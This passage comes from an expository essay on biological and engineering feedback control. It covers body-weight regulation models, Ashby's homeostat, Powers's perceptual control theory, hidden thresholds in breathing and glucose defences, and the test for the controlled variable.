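The Minnesota Experiment, published in 1950, is hard to explain with the settling-point model alone. Men of normal weight went on a very low-calorie diet and lost about a quarter of their weight before reaching a plateau, as the model predicts. But when the restriction ended they regained weight fast, which suggests they were eating more than before. A later analysis linked the overeating to the experience of restriction and to how much fat and, to a lesser extent, lean tissue each man had lost.

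Overfeeding gives a similar but weaker result. *Body weight regulation models in humans* (Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani, 2025) describes a 1995 study in which people overate for six weeks, then ate freely for another six and lost on average 55 per cent of what they had gained. They may have gone back to their usual habits. Habit is a weaker explanation for why people who take SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that make the kidneys excrete glucose, lose less weight than the lost energy predicts. They don't notice the energy loss, so they are not reacting to the experience of dieting.

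The set-point model has its own difficulty explaining the spread of obesity. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues report that 4.6 per cent of the world's adults had obesity in 1980 and 14.0 per cent in 2019. A defender can say that set points have risen, but people also gain weight when they marry, go to college or move from Asia to a western country. Speakman and colleagues object that a point that moves with marital status can hardly be called set. Another defence is that people with obesity have become resistant to leptin. In one trial, injections raised leptin in the blood to 19 times the level in the placebo group, but people lost only a moderate and highly variable amount of weight. Resistance would explain this result, but so would the view that high leptin never did much to limit weight.

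The dual-intervention-point model explains the variation between people better. Body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) ranges from about 16 to 36 among Pima people in a remote part of Mexico, and from about 16 to 70 among Pima people in the United States. The lower end is about the same in both groups, but the upper end is much higher in the United States, as one would expect if rich food lets each person drift up towards a different upper boundary.

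People with obesity often struggle to lose even 5 per cent of their weight, although the dual-intervention-point model implies that they should be far above their lower boundary and meet no resistance. Their energy expenditure also adjusts to the loss, and some trials, though not all, find increased hunger. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues suggest that awareness of being on a diet might cause some of the hunger, and cite people who lost about 2 per cent of their weight in two weeks on a diet low in ultra-processed food with no apparent change in appetite. That loss is small, so the result doesn't settle much. A better test would compare how very lean people and people with obesity respond to starvation. The dual-intervention-point model predicts a stronger response in the lean group, while the set-point model predicts a similar response in both.

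Researchers haven't yet run decisive tests, or even agreed on the controlled variable, which might be weight, fat, lean tissue or stored carbohydrate. Speakman and Hall, in *Models of body weight and fatness regulation*, list seven models, including a dynamic-equilibrium model in which the regulation of fat around a reference point is an illusion. The strongest evidence for active control concerns weight loss. For weight gain, a wide range within which the body hardly regulates weight seems at least as plausible as a single target.

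### Stricter control in one direction

A norm may be strict in one direction and lax in the other. Park and Van Leeuwen offer a general explanation in *The Asymmetric Behavioral Homeostasis Hypothesis* (2014). Many houses in northern Europe have heating but no cooling, because a few uncomfortable days each summer don't justify the price of a second system. Natural selection may have shaped bodies in a similar way. When deviation in one direction is much more harmful, and controlling both directions takes a lot of resources, the body may tightly control only the more harmful direction.

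Some norms work as minimums, much as a heater set to 20 °C keeps a room at 20 °C or above. The body tolerates high blood glucose better than low blood glucose, which threatens life sooner. Hunger drives people to look for food far more urgently than fullness drives them to get rid of it. If two metres is a safe distance from a venomous snake, someone one metre away will feel an urge to back off, but someone three metres away will feel no matching urge to move closer.

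The response to leptin also seems lopsided, sharp when leptin falls and weak when it rises. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues add a reason unrelated to famine, which is that the body must allow weight to rise during growth and pregnancy. A rise can also be more dangerous than a fall. Core temperature, for example, is within a few degrees of the upper limit for survival but a few tens of degrees above the lower one, and most of the brain's temperature-sensitive neurons respond to warmth.

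The psychological side of the hypothesis has less support. Reminders of disease make people more inclined to avoid others who look ill, and Park and Van Leeuwen predict that reassurance will not reduce this tendency as much as reminders increase it. They note that psychologists have rarely tried to push such motives below their usual level, and that failed attempts may have gone unpublished. They suggest that a lack of successful cases would itself be evidence for their prediction, but it is weak evidence if few people have looked.

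### Norms that shift with expected demand

Some norms change on a schedule, before any disturbance arrives. A programmable thermostat can lower its norm to 17 °C at night and raise it to 20 °C half an hour before the household gets up. Human blood pressure falls during sleep and rises around waking, and core temperature also follows a daily cycle. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer named this kind of regulation allostasis, meaning stability through change. They proposed that the brain predicts what the body will need and adjusts the body's internal conditions beforehand, instead of holding them constant.

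Allostasis is easy to confuse with feedforward control because both involve anticipation, but only allostasis changes the norm itself. A heater that responds to an outdoor thermometer uses feedforward control, changing its output so that the room can stay at 20 °C. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. A rise in blood pressure before exercise, for example, might reflect a higher norm or only an early response to the coming demand. One way to tell is to disturb the variable at its new level and see whether the body defends that level, which would show that the norm has moved.

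Allostasis conflicts with the textbook version of homeostasis, in which each variable has one fixed set point, but it doesn't clearly contradict Cannon, who expected conditions in the body to vary. Allostasis also allows for a different kind of failure. If the thermostat's schedule is set for people who get up at seven, it will heat an empty house throughout a holiday, even though the sensor, heater and feedback loop all work. Sterling argued that some chronic high blood pressure is similar, in that the pressure suits a demand the brain has learned to expect and regulation has not broken down. If he was right, the body will resist a drug that lowers the pressure without changing the expectation.

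### Ashby's homeostat

Some mechanism has to determine when and how a norm should change. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes one that needs neither foresight nor instructions. Ashby wanted to explain how a kitten that at first behaves unpredictably near a fire, perhaps walking almost into it, ends up sitting where it is warm but does not get burned. An organism must keep certain **essential variables**, such as body temperature, within limits to survive. Ashby proposed that the organism's ways of behaving change whenever one of these variables goes outside its limits, and stop changing once it stays within them.

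He built a machine, the homeostat, to test the idea. It worked as follows.

1. Each of its four units carried a pivoted magnet, and how far the magnet had swung from its central position was that unit's main variable.
2. Each unit sent the other three an electric current proportional to its magnet's swing. The incoming currents pushed each magnet one way or the other, so every magnet affected every other.
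3. Adjustable components fixed the direction and strength of each of these effects. With some settings the magnets returned to the centre and resisted any attempt to displace them. With others they swung away from it ever faster.
4. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved on, replacing some of the settings with new ones. Ashby had taken the values from a table of random numbers. Each unit's switch had 25 positions, which gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.
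5. The switch kept stepping while the magnet was beyond the limit. When a combination brought the magnets back, the relay opened and the machine kept that combination.

In one run Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection, so that its corrections pushed the magnet the wrong way. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, the unit went through three unstable settings before reaching a stable one. In another run he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, which he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat became unstable, reset itself and settled. When he removed the fibre it became unstable again, because its new settings were stable only with the fibre in place.

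Ashby called this property ultrastability, and compared it with the stability of an automatic pilot. If a mechanic wires an ordinary autopilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, the autopilot makes a small roll worse and worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable pilot would also worsen the roll at first, but the growing roll would trigger resets until one of them corrected it.

The homeostat has norms at two levels. In a stable arrangement the magnets return toward the centre, which is the lower norm. The upper norm is the 45-degree limits, which determine which arrangements the machine keeps. Resets change whether and how the magnets return to the centre, but they do not move the centre. If the stepping switch changed a threshold or a dial instead of a connection, however, the same process would select among lower norms. The upper norm is implicit, since it depends on when the relay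 closes. In an organism, such a limit must lie well inside the range compatible with life, because a reset triggered only by fatal overheating would come too late.

The search is blind and can take very long. If each of ten parts has an even chance of being right, and all of them must be right at once, a random search takes about a thousand attempts on average. With a hundred parts, it takes about 10³⁰. Ashby recognised that ultrastability alone was not enough for large systems in which everything affects everything else, and argued that some parts must be able to stay constant for a time while others adapt.

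Ashby's animal examples also vary in how well they fit. When irritating carmine grains keep reaching *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, it bends aside, then reverses the beating of its hairs, then contracts into its tube, and finally leaves the tube and swims away. Ashby took this as trial and selection. Yet *Stentor* usually reacts in the same order, with the most drastic reaction last, which looks more like an inherited sequence than a random search.

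### Norms set by higher loops

In an ordinary heating system, one loop can set the norm of another continuously and without any randomness. Suppose that a boiler has its own loop for holding its water at a required temperature, and that the room thermostat decides what that temperature should be:

norm for the water = 40 + 5 × (20 − room temperature)

When the room is at 20 °C, the boiler's target water temperature is 40 °C, and when the room is at 18 °C, the target is 50 °C. The output of the room's loop is the norm of the boiler's loop. Engineers call this cascade control. One advantage is that the boiler's loop can correct a drop in gas pressure before the room has noticeably cooled.

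Powers built a theory of behaviour on this arrangement. He held that organisms control what they perceive rather than what they do, varying their actions so that their perceptions match internal references. The loops form a hierarchy, and higher loops control more complex perceptions by setting the references for lower ones. To make a sentence read a certain way, someone writing a letter needs particular words, which require particular pen movements, which require particular muscle tensions. If the paper slips, the muscle tensions change to keep the sentence the same. Powers also devised an experimental test that disturbs a perception to find out whether a loop controls it.

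On this theory, most norms are explicit, since a signal from a higher level carries each one, but few last long. The norm for a muscle's tension may change many times in a second. A lower norm can also change greatly while the organism's ultimate goals stay the same, just as the boiler's norm rises from 40 to 50 °C to meet an unchanged norm for the room.

The hierarchy must stop somewhere, or every norm would need a higher loop to set it. Powers ended it with intrinsic variables, which have inherited references. When one of them departs from its reference, the hierarchy reorganises by trial and error until the gap shrinks. This is close to Ashby's scheme, in which a few fixed norms control a system of adjustable ones. In his foreword to Powers's collected papers, the psychologist Richard Marken claims that control theory can model all behaviour, from tensing muscles to writing poems, but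 he grants that the hierarchy still faces many tests.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, disputes claims of this scope in *Re SMTM*. He is responding to a series of essays by the blog SlimeMoldTimeMold that treats feedback loops as a unified theory of the brain, but much of his argument also applies to Marken's claim. He accepts that such loops exist and matter, but points out that nobody looks for one theory of the body to explain both the shoulder's ball-and-socket joint and the kidney's filtering of blood. He sees no more reason to expect one theory of all the parts of the brain.

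Byrnes also doubts that the brain's feedback loops look much like thermostats. Certain neurons in the hypothalamus help control hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while leptin and a hormone from a full gut inhibit them. Their activity affects appetite, heat production and tolerance of pain. He regards this as feedback control without a clear set point or comparator, which makes it another case of an implicit norm.

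Byrnes's other arguments concern behaviour that no present error seems to explain. People sometimes drink less so that they won't need a toilet later, even though the bladder's error is currently zero. Angry people often look for further reasons to be angry, although an error signal should drive behaviour that reduces it. If laughter counts as correcting a shortage of laughter, then any pleasure corrects some shortage, and the theory explains nothing. Byrnes proposes instead that homeostatic loops contribute to reward signals, and that the brain learns from reward which voluntary actions to take.

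A follower of Powers could reply to the first example that the person controls a perception of how the evening is likely to go. That may be so, but the reply works only if we can establish independently which perception the person controls. Otherwise the theorist can invent a new controlled variable for every action, and the reply has the same problem as the shortage of laughter.

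## How a norm can exist without ever being under strain

A building's main heating system keeps it at 20 °C. A backup heater has its own thermostat, which switches it on if the temperature drops below 12 °C. The main system never fails, so in thirty years the backup never comes on. The backup's norm is a minimum, so 20 °C counts as no error and the heater has had nothing to correct. Unlike the chambers in the mine, this building faces plenty of disturbances, but the frost and open doors of each winter strain only the main system's norm.

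The building next door is identical, except that an electrician accidentally cut the wire to its backup heater. As in the mine, the temperature records match, at least while the main systems work. Suppose that when either building is unheated, the difference between its temperature and the outside temperature halves every 16 hours, and that both main systems fail when it is 0 °C outside. After about 12 hours, both buildings are at 12 °C. The intact backup then comes on and holds its building at that temperature, while the other building cools to 6 °C over the next 16 hours.

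Not every failure of the main system would expose the cut wire. If engineers restored the heating within six hours, neither building would get as cold as 12 °C, even at −10 °C outside. If it was 13 °C outside, neither would get that cold however long the repair took. The intact heater's norm might therefore never show in its behavior, for several reasons, whether or not the heater has a goal during its idle years.

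### Four kinds of silence

A norm is silent if the record of the controlled variable never shows the system correcting an error. The backup heater's norm could be silent for any of four reasons.

| Reason | Example | Error | Corrective effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance comes | it is always 20 °C outside | none | none |
| Disturbances stay within a tolerated band | a short power cut lets the building cool to 14 °C | none | none |
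| Another loop corrects first | the main system holds 20 °C through a frost | none for the backup | none by the backup, perhaps a lot by the main system |
| Anticipation cancels the disturbance | the main system is out of use, and an outdoor thermometer makes the backup supply the right amount of heat before the building falls below 12 °C | none, if the rule is accurate | possibly large |

Even drift within the tolerated band makes it easier for a second disturbance to push the building past the backup's limit. At 14 °C, the building is two degrees from that limit instead of eight.

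When another loop corrects deviations first, whether a norm goes untested depends on how it is set relative to the other loop's norm. If someone set the backup heater to 21 °C and left the main system at 20 °C, the backup would do all the heating and the main system would be idle, although nothing else about either machine had changed.

When a system anticipates disturbances, its norm triggers no corrections but is still under strain. If it is −10 °C outside, the backup must keep the building 22 degrees warmer than the outside air to hold it at 12 °C.

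### Large effort behind a steady reading

*Glycemic thresholds for activation of glucose counterregulatory systems* (Schwartz, Clutter and colleagues, 1987) reports an experiment that measured this kind of hidden effort directly. Ten healthy young adults received a constant infusion of insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, for six hours, while a machine measured their glucose and infused enough sugar to hold it near 90 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). The average at the end of each hour stayed between 90 and 93, so the glucose readings alone did not show that the sugar needed to keep it there had risen from 6.0 to 10.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per minute (from about 25 to 42 grams an hour for a 70 kg adult).

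Here the machine made the effort, so the experimenters could measure it, but the body makes similar efforts. Hoelzer, Dalsky and colleagues (1986) note in *Glucoregulation during exercise* that glucose use rises sharply during moderate exercise, but production normally rises to match it and blood glucose does not become low.

Breathing is a more extreme case. Parkes (2013), in *Evaluating the Importance of the Carotid Chemoreceptors in Controlling Breathing during Exercise*, reports that from rest to maximum exercise, oxygen consumption rises up to about 23-fold and breathing up to about 35-fold. Yet the pressure of carbon dioxide in the arteries does not consistently rise by more than about 2 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and in severe exercise it falls.

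Feedback from carbon dioxide can't easily explain this steadiness. If a rise of 2 mmHg were to raise breathing to 100 litres a minute, each mmHg would have to add about 50 litres a minute. When experimenters raised carbon dioxide artificially during exercise, each mmHg added no more than about 7 litres a minute. An integral controller could in principle sustain heavy breathing without lasting error. But when carbon dioxide falls below its resting level in severe exercise, such a controller should reduce breathing, unless its norm has fallen too. Some other signal probably matches breathing to exercise, but as of 2013 physiologists had not identified it.

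Strain may also show up across many measurements when no single one reveals it. In *Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation*, Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues (2021) review evidence that when a group of similar organisms is under load, their physiological measurements usually vary more and correlate more strongly, even before obvious symptoms appear. For example, they compared the correlations among blood fats in newborn babies in a far-northern city with those in newborns in temperate Siberia. Such changes can indicate that a group is adapting to something, but not which norm is under strain.

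### Breathing and low oxygen

At rest, carbon dioxide is by far the strongest chemical stimulus to breathing. According to *Respiratory drive*, each extra mmHg of carbon dioxide in the arteries increases breathing by 2 to 3 litres a minute on average, though healthy people range from 0.6 to 8. A separate response to low oxygen, which depends on sensors beside the main arteries of the neck called carotid chemoreceptors, adds little in ordinary conditions.

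Weil, Byrne-Quinn and colleagues (1970), in *Hypoxic ventilatory drive in normal man*, measured this response in ten men. Over 15 to 20 minutes they added nitrogen to the air the men breathed, until the oxygen pressure in the air sacs of the lungs had fallen from 120 to 40 mmHg. They also added carbon dioxide, because the men would otherwise have breathed it out faster and lowered its level. The results fitted the formula

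V = V₀ + A/(P − 32)

where V is the volume breathed in litres a minute, P is the oxygen pressure, V₀ is the level that breathing approaches when oxygen is very plentiful, and A measures the strength of the response. With the average values, 4.8 for V₀ and 180 for A, the formula gives about 7 litres a minute at 100 mmHg, 11 at 60 and 27 at 40. The first drop of 40 mmHg adds less than 4 litres, and the next drop of 20 adds about 16.

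The breathing response to low oxygen usually stays small because the body is already adjusting breathing to control carbon dioxide. Breathing that removes carbon dioxide also brings in oxygen, so a healthy person at low altitude who breathes enough to control carbon dioxide will normally have plenty of oxygen. In thin mountain air, controlling carbon dioxide no longer ensures enough oxygen. Low oxygen becomes the dominant stimulus once arterial oxygen falls to about 60 mmHg, according to *Intermittent hypoxia interventions for inducing ventilatory acclimatization to high altitude?*. The strength of the response varies up to fivefold between people, a difference that would be hard to notice in their everyday breathing at sea level.

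It is less clear whether the body tolerates the first 40 mmHg of the fall or is hardly disturbed by it. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, gives up little of it until the pressure falls to roughly the range where breathing begins to rise steeply. Weil and colleagues found that breathing in four men rose almost linearly as the oxygen content of their blood fell. If the controlled variable is closer to oxygen content than to pressure, there is no wide tolerated band, because the content has barely changed over the first 40 mmHg. Weil and colleagues thought their data suggested, but did not prove, that the supply of oxygen to the sensors mattered.

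The low-oxygen response can also be weak when there is a real shortage. In six of the men, lowering carbon dioxide by 5 mmHg cut A from about 180 to 30. A drop in oxygen from 60 to 40 mmHg would then add less than 3 litres a minute to breathing, instead of 16. *The Fundamentals of Respiratory Physiology to Manage the COVID-19 Pandemic* also reports that carbon dioxide 5 to 10 mmHg below normal flattens the response. This differs from the four kinds of silence in the table because oxygen has fallen, but the state of another loop, the one that regulates carbon dioxide, is weakening the correction.

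Losing the nerves from the carotid chemoreceptors is roughly like cutting the wire. The chemoreceptors are the only known sensors that make people breathe more when oxygen is low, but Parkes reports that people without working nerves from them still match their breathing to exercise. Such a person could breathe normally on a run but fail to breathe more in thin air. The comparison is imperfect because these sensors also respond to carbon dioxide and acidity. Many of the key experiments on them also involved only a few people.

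### The defences against low blood glucose

The body has several defences against low blood glucose, which start at different glucose levels. When glucose falls to about 81 mg/dl, still within the normal range, the pancreas releases less insulin, according to *Hierarchy of physiological responses to hypoglycemia* (1997). In people without diabetes, this reduction can nearly always prevent a serious fall, as *Brain glucose metabolism during hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes* explains, so the later defences are rarely needed. These include the hormones glucagon and adrenaline, which make the liver release glucose, and symptoms such as sweating and hunger, which prompt a person to eat.

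To observe the later defences, researchers have to keep blood insulin from falling. On another day of their experiment, Schwartz and colleagues gave the same people the same insulin infusion but let glucose fall in hourly steps from 90 to 40 mg/dl. The volunteers' own insulin secretion dropped sharply, but the infusion kept the insulin in their blood high.

Mitrakou, Ryan and colleagues (1991), in *Hierarchy of glycemic thresholds for counterregulatory hormone secretion, symptoms, and cerebral dysfunction*, ran a similar experiment on another ten people. Verhulst, Fabricius and colleagues (2022), in *Glycaemic thresholds for counterregulatory hormone and symptom responses to hypoglycaemia*, pooled 63 such studies, 51 of which included people without diabetes. The table gives the glucose level, in mg/dl, at which each response began in people without diabetes.

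| Response | Schwartz and colleagues | Mitrakou and colleagues | Verhulst and colleagues (medians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenaline rises | 69 | 68 | 68 |
| Glucagon rises | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Growth hormone rises | 66 | 67 | 68 |
| Cortisol rises | 58 | – | 63 |
| Warning symptoms, such as sweating and a pounding heart | 53 (all symptoms) | 58 | 61 |
| Symptoms of a brain short of glucose, such as confusion | – | 51 | 61 |
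| Scores on tests of thinking fall | – | 49 | – |

In all three sets of results, the main hormones respond before symptoms appear. Mitrakou and colleagues also found that warning symptoms began before thinking suffered, which would give a person time to eat while still thinking clearly. Verhulst and colleagues found no gap between the two kinds of symptom. But most of the pooled experiments lowered glucose in steps of 10 mg/dl or more, which may be too large to detect the 7 mg/dl gap that Mitrakou and colleagues measured. The pooled thresholds also varied widely, with the middle half of the estimates for glucagon ranging from about 54 to 68 mg/dl.

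How often these defences seem to act depends partly on how researchers define a threshold. Schwartz and colleagues counted a response only once it clearly exceeded its range on the day glucose was held steady. Average adrenaline had already doubled as glucose fell from 90 to 80, and they thought its true threshold might be above 70, perhaps above 80. If so, the hormone may make small corrections within the normal range. Glucose can also fall to 70 or below after a meal in people without diabetes, though such readings are uncommon, according to *Pharmacologic inhibition of somatostatin receptor 2 to restore glucagon counterregulation in diabetes*. These norms are therefore active more often than the backup heater's.

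### How low glucose weakens the defences against it

Turning the backup heater's dial down from 12 to 5 °C would leave the building's temperature record unchanged. The body's defences against low glucose can change in a similar way. Heller and Cryer (1991), in *Reduced neuroendocrine and symptomatic responses to subsequent hypoglycemia*, lowered glucose to 50 mg/dl on two consecutive mornings in nine people without diabetes. On the afternoon between, they held it at about 54 mg/dl for two hours on one occasion and at about 90 on another. The next morning's adrenaline, glucagon, cortisol and symptom responses were all weaker after the low afternoon, but none were weaker after the normal one.

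This weakening can be dangerous in type 1 diabetes. Injected insulin does not fall when glucose falls, and the glucagon response usually disappears within a few years of diagnosis, so people with the condition depend heavily on adrenaline and symptoms. Dagogo-Jack, Craft and Cryer (1993), in *Hypoglycemia-associated Autonomic Failure in Insulin-dependent Diabetes Mellitus*, compared patients on mornings after an afternoon of low glucose and mornings after an afternoon of high glucose. When they lowered glucose to 50 mg/dl in seven patients, adrenaline averaged 1,160 picomoles per litre after the low-glucose afternoon and 2,040 after the high-glucose one. In a separate test, eight patients received a steady dose of insulin, and their glucose fell to 46 mg/dl after a low-glucose afternoon, compared with 59 mg/dl at the same point after a high-glucose one.

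A weaker response at one glucose level could mean that either the norm or the gain has fallen. After the low afternoon, patients had the same symptom score, 22, at 50 mg/dl as they had at about 60 after the high afternoon, which suggests that the norm had fallen by about 10 mg/dl. A lower gain could also produce this result, and the experiment did not include glucose levels below 50, which could have distinguished the two. Exhaustion of the adrenal glands is a less likely explanation. Rattarasarn, Dagogo-Jack and colleagues (1994), in *Hypoglycemia-induced autonomic failure in IDDM is specific for stimulus of hypoglycemia*, concluded that the weakening was specific to low glucose and did not result simply from earlier activation of the same nerves and glands.

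The glucose level at which harm begins doesn't seem to fall nearly as much as the level that triggers the hormone response. Hvidberg, Fanelli and colleagues (1996), in *Impact of recent antecedent hypoglycemia on hypoglycemic cognitive dysfunction in nondiabetic humans*, gave 16 healthy adults four tests of thinking while lowering their glucose. After an afternoon of low glucose, their hormone responses were weaker, but their thinking generally suffered at about the same glucose levels as before, though performance on two of the tests declined slightly less between 50 and 45 mg/dl.

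Dagogo-Jack and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which each episode of low glucose weakens the defences and so makes another more likely. Avoiding low glucose can partly break the cycle. *Reversal of hypoglycemia unawareness, but not defective glucose counterregulation, in IDDM* reports that patients who had lost their warning symptoms began to regain them within three days and had normal symptoms after three to four weeks, but their hormone responses did not increase. *Hierarchy of physiological responses to hypoglycemia*, however, holds that the adrenaline response at least partly recovers. A patient who can feel the warnings again may still have weakened hormonal defences.

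In healthy people, reduced insulin secretion would usually keep glucose high enough to hide such a shift. Heller and Cryer's volunteers could have gone home with weaker defences and still had normal glucose readings the next day. But low glucose itself caused the change in these experiments, so they do not show that a norm drifts through disuse. An untested norm might still shift through ageing or damage, and ordinary readings would be just as unlikely to reveal it.

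## How to find a norm that ordinary behaviour does not show

Better records of ordinary behaviour can fail to reveal a hidden norm, even when disturbances threaten the norm every day, because good control removes the pattern an observer would look for. For example, a heater's output can be unrelated to the temperature of the room it heats when that temperature is well controlled.

### Why watching is not enough

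Suppose an integral controller has a norm of 20 °C, and each degree of error changes the heater's output by two degrees of warming an hour. The outside temperature falls steadily from 10 to 0 °C over ten hours, rises back to 10 °C over the next ten, and then repeats the cycle. Except for a short transition whenever the outside temperature changes direction, the room stays at 19.5 °C while it gets colder outside and at 20.5 °C while it gets warmer.

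| Hours into the cycle | Outside temperature (°C) | Heater output (degrees of warming) | Room temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 15 | 19.5 |
| 8.5 | 1.5 | 18 | 19.5 |
| 12.5 | 2.5 | 18 | 20.5 |
| 15.5 | 5.5 | 15 | 20.5 |
| 18.5 | 8.5 | 12 | 20.5 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, with 0 meaning no such relation. In these readings, the correlation between the heater's output and the outside temperature is −0.98. The correlation between its output and the room's temperature is exactly 0, because each output occurs once when the room is cool and once when it is warm. The heater senses only the room's temperature, but someone who saw only the correlations would probably conclude that it responds to the outdoor air and not to the room.

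Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, found the same pattern in a simulated integral controller with a randomly varying disturbance. Over 1,000 seconds, the correlation was −0.999 between output and disturbance, 0.002 between output and controlled variable, and 0.043 between disturbance and controlled variable. He treats values below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. The disturbance affected the output only through the controlled variable, which correlated with neither of them.

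In an integral controller, the error determines how fast the output changes. Kennaway proves that when a smoothly varying quantity ends a period at the level where it began, its correlation with its own rate of change over that period is zero. The controller's output therefore has zero correlation with the error over such a period, and collecting more data doesn't reveal the link between them.

Many methods for inferring causes from observational data assume "faithfulness", roughly, that causes correlate with their effects. Kennaway argues that no method that needs this assumption works on control systems. He supports this with simulations and proofs, but leaves open how badly the problem affects real data, such as measurements of gene activity.

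According to an article in The Psychologist, Powers's theory predicts that whenever a system controls its input at a fixed value, its input and output will have no reliable statistical relationship. That seems too broad. A proportional controller's output is a fixed multiple of its error, so the output and the sensed variable correlate perfectly while the norm stays fixed. However, the variable may move too little for an observer to detect the correlation. With a gain of 99, a proportional heater lets the room vary only from 19.8 to 19.9 °C while the outside temperature varies from 0 to 10 °C, and most household thermometers would not show the difference.

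The controlled variable is even harder to identify when an observer cannot measure every disturbance. In Kennaway's simulation, the output and the disturbance add up exactly to the controlled variable, so their sum has a correlation of 1 with it. He then supposed that the observer could measure only some of the disturbances, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation. The correlation fell to 0.13, because the unmeasured disturbances varied about seven times as much as the controlled variable.

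A record of actions can also reflect the surroundings more than whoever is acting. Powers asked people to hold a bar of light steady on a screen by moving a handle, while a computer added a disturbance they could not see. He then changed the handle so that it had a third as much effect on the bar near the centre of the screen as at the edges. Most people noticed nothing, but the curve relating their hand movements to the disturbance changed to match the handle's new effect. An experimenter who saw only that curve could easily mistake a property of the equipment for a fact about people.

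These observers all have some variation to study, but in the mine's undisturbed chambers the temperature and the heater's output are both constant, so they have no correlation.

### The test for the controlled variable

An observer can find such a norm by intervening. In Powers's test for the controlled variable, the observer looks for a disturbance that should have an effect but has little or none.

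1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Work out how far a particular disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance and compare the actual change with the prediction. If they match, the system is not controlling that variable under those conditions.
4. If the actual change is much smaller, find out what is opposing the disturbance.
5. Stop the system from sensing the variable, but leave it able to affect the variable. If the guess was right, control should fail.
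6. If control continues, guess again and repeat the test.

Powers illustrates the procedure with a driver on a straight, empty road. A passenger quietly pushes on the steering wheel. At 55 miles per hour, the push would soon send the car out of its lane, but the driver pushes back and the car stays in it. The driver could be controlling the car's position on the road or only the position of the wheel, since both remain nearly constant.

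To find out whether a driver is controlling the position of the steering wheel or the position of the car in its lane, a passenger takes over the wheel and turns it a little whenever the driver calls "left" or "right". A cardboard shield hides the wheel, so the driver can neither see nor feel it. When the passenger adds extra turns, the driver still calls out corrections that cancel them. The driver therefore isn't controlling the wheel's position. If the driver takes the wheel back and the passenger blocks the view of the road instead, the driver can no longer keep the car in its lane.

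A driving simulator would allow a finer test. If an experimenter shifted the picture of the road slightly to one side, the driver would steer until the picture looked right, and the simulated car would end up off course. The controlled variable would then be something in the picture, and blurring different parts of the picture would help identify it.

The same approach can locate the norm itself, because corrective effort stops when outside influences alone hold the variable at its norm. Powers applies this to an animal that gets a food pellet after every n presses of a lever. If the animal controls how fast it receives food, and an experimenter adds free pellets, then

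presses per hour = n × (norm − free pellets per hour)

Suppose the norm is 30 pellets an hour and each pellet takes 10 presses. Twenty free pellets an hour should reduce pressing from 300 to 100 times an hour, and 30 should end it. Powers reports that earlier observations agree with the prediction about when pressing stops.

### A measure of stability

The comparison between predicted and actual change can be a single number. Powers calls it the stability factor:

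S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

V_obs is the variable's observed variance, the average squared distance from its mean. V_exp is the variance it would have if the system's output and the disturbance acted on it independently, which is the sum of the variances each contributes. If S is zero, the system does not control the variable. If S is negative, the system's behaviour steadies the variable, and if S is positive, the behaviour makes it less steady.

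In the six heater readings, the output has a variance of 6 and the outside temperature has a variance of 6.25, so V_exp is 12.25. The room's temperature has a variance of only 0.25. The ratio of V_exp to the room's variance is 49, its square root is 7, and S is −6. The standard deviation of the room's temperature is a seventh of what it would be if the heater's output were unrelated to the weather.

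Powers found similar figures for people, with S typically between −4 and −9 when someone controlled a bar on a screen. In one experiment, a single handle moved four bars, two of them in the opposite direction to the others, and each bar had its own disturbance. The person chose one bar and held it steady. For bars that people were not controlling, S ranged from −1 to 1 in short runs and was close to 0 in ten-minute runs. The person lost control of the chosen bar when it was covered with cardboard, but covering the others made no difference.

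The calculation can detect control only of the quantity the experimenter has guessed. When Powers asked people to hold some other aspect of the display constant, many eventually found that they could keep two bars level with each other while both moved up and down, or keep three bars in a straight line. He counted 16 quantities that a person could control with that one handle, though only one at a time. An experimenter who calculated S separately for each bar might well conclude that the person was controlling nothing.

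S also has no defined value for the chambers in the mine, where both variances are zero. Someone has to supply a disturbance first.

### Marken's demonstration

A computer can run the test quickly enough to follow a person's changes of mind. In *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, Marken describes a program that shows three characters and a stream of doughnuts. The user picks one character and moves it with the mouse to dodge or bite the doughnuts. The mouse moves all three characters at once, and the program adds a different varying disturbance to each. According to Marken, nobody can tell which character the user has picked just by watching the movements.

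The computer continuously calculates the correlation between each character's movement and the disturbance to that character. To move a character as intended, the user must cancel its disturbance, so the chosen character has the lowest correlation. The mouse movements that cancel one disturbance do not systematically cancel the other two. If the intended movement and the three disturbances all vary independently and by equal amounts, perfect control would give a correlation of 0 for the chosen character and about 0.58 for each of the others.

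When the computer identifies the chosen character, the character changes its appearance, and the user can switch to another. Marken reports that the computer can identify which character the user is moving on purpose, but he gives no error rate and says only that it "should" keep up as the user switches. The demonstration shows that the method can work when someone has already narrowed the possibilities to three. It also improves on S, which assumes that the norm stays constant during the test, by letting the user keep changing where the character should be, as long as those changes are unrelated to the disturbances.

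A companion program on Marken's website, MindReadings' *Detection of Intention*, reverses the roles. Three cars follow a red car, but only one is controlling its position behind the red car. The other two happen to be on the same path. All three look alike until the viewer moves the mouse to change the red car's course, and then the car that is controlling its position changes course too. The two backup heaters are similar, because their records also match until something changes.

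A single object may have several properties that someone could be controlling. In MindReadings' *Control of Perception*, users try to control one property of a rectangle (its angle, shape or area) while the other two vary. After 50 seconds, a graph shows all three, and the line for the chosen property is nearly flat if control was good. Asking only whether the user was controlling "the rectangle" would not show which property they were controlling.

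### How the test can mislead

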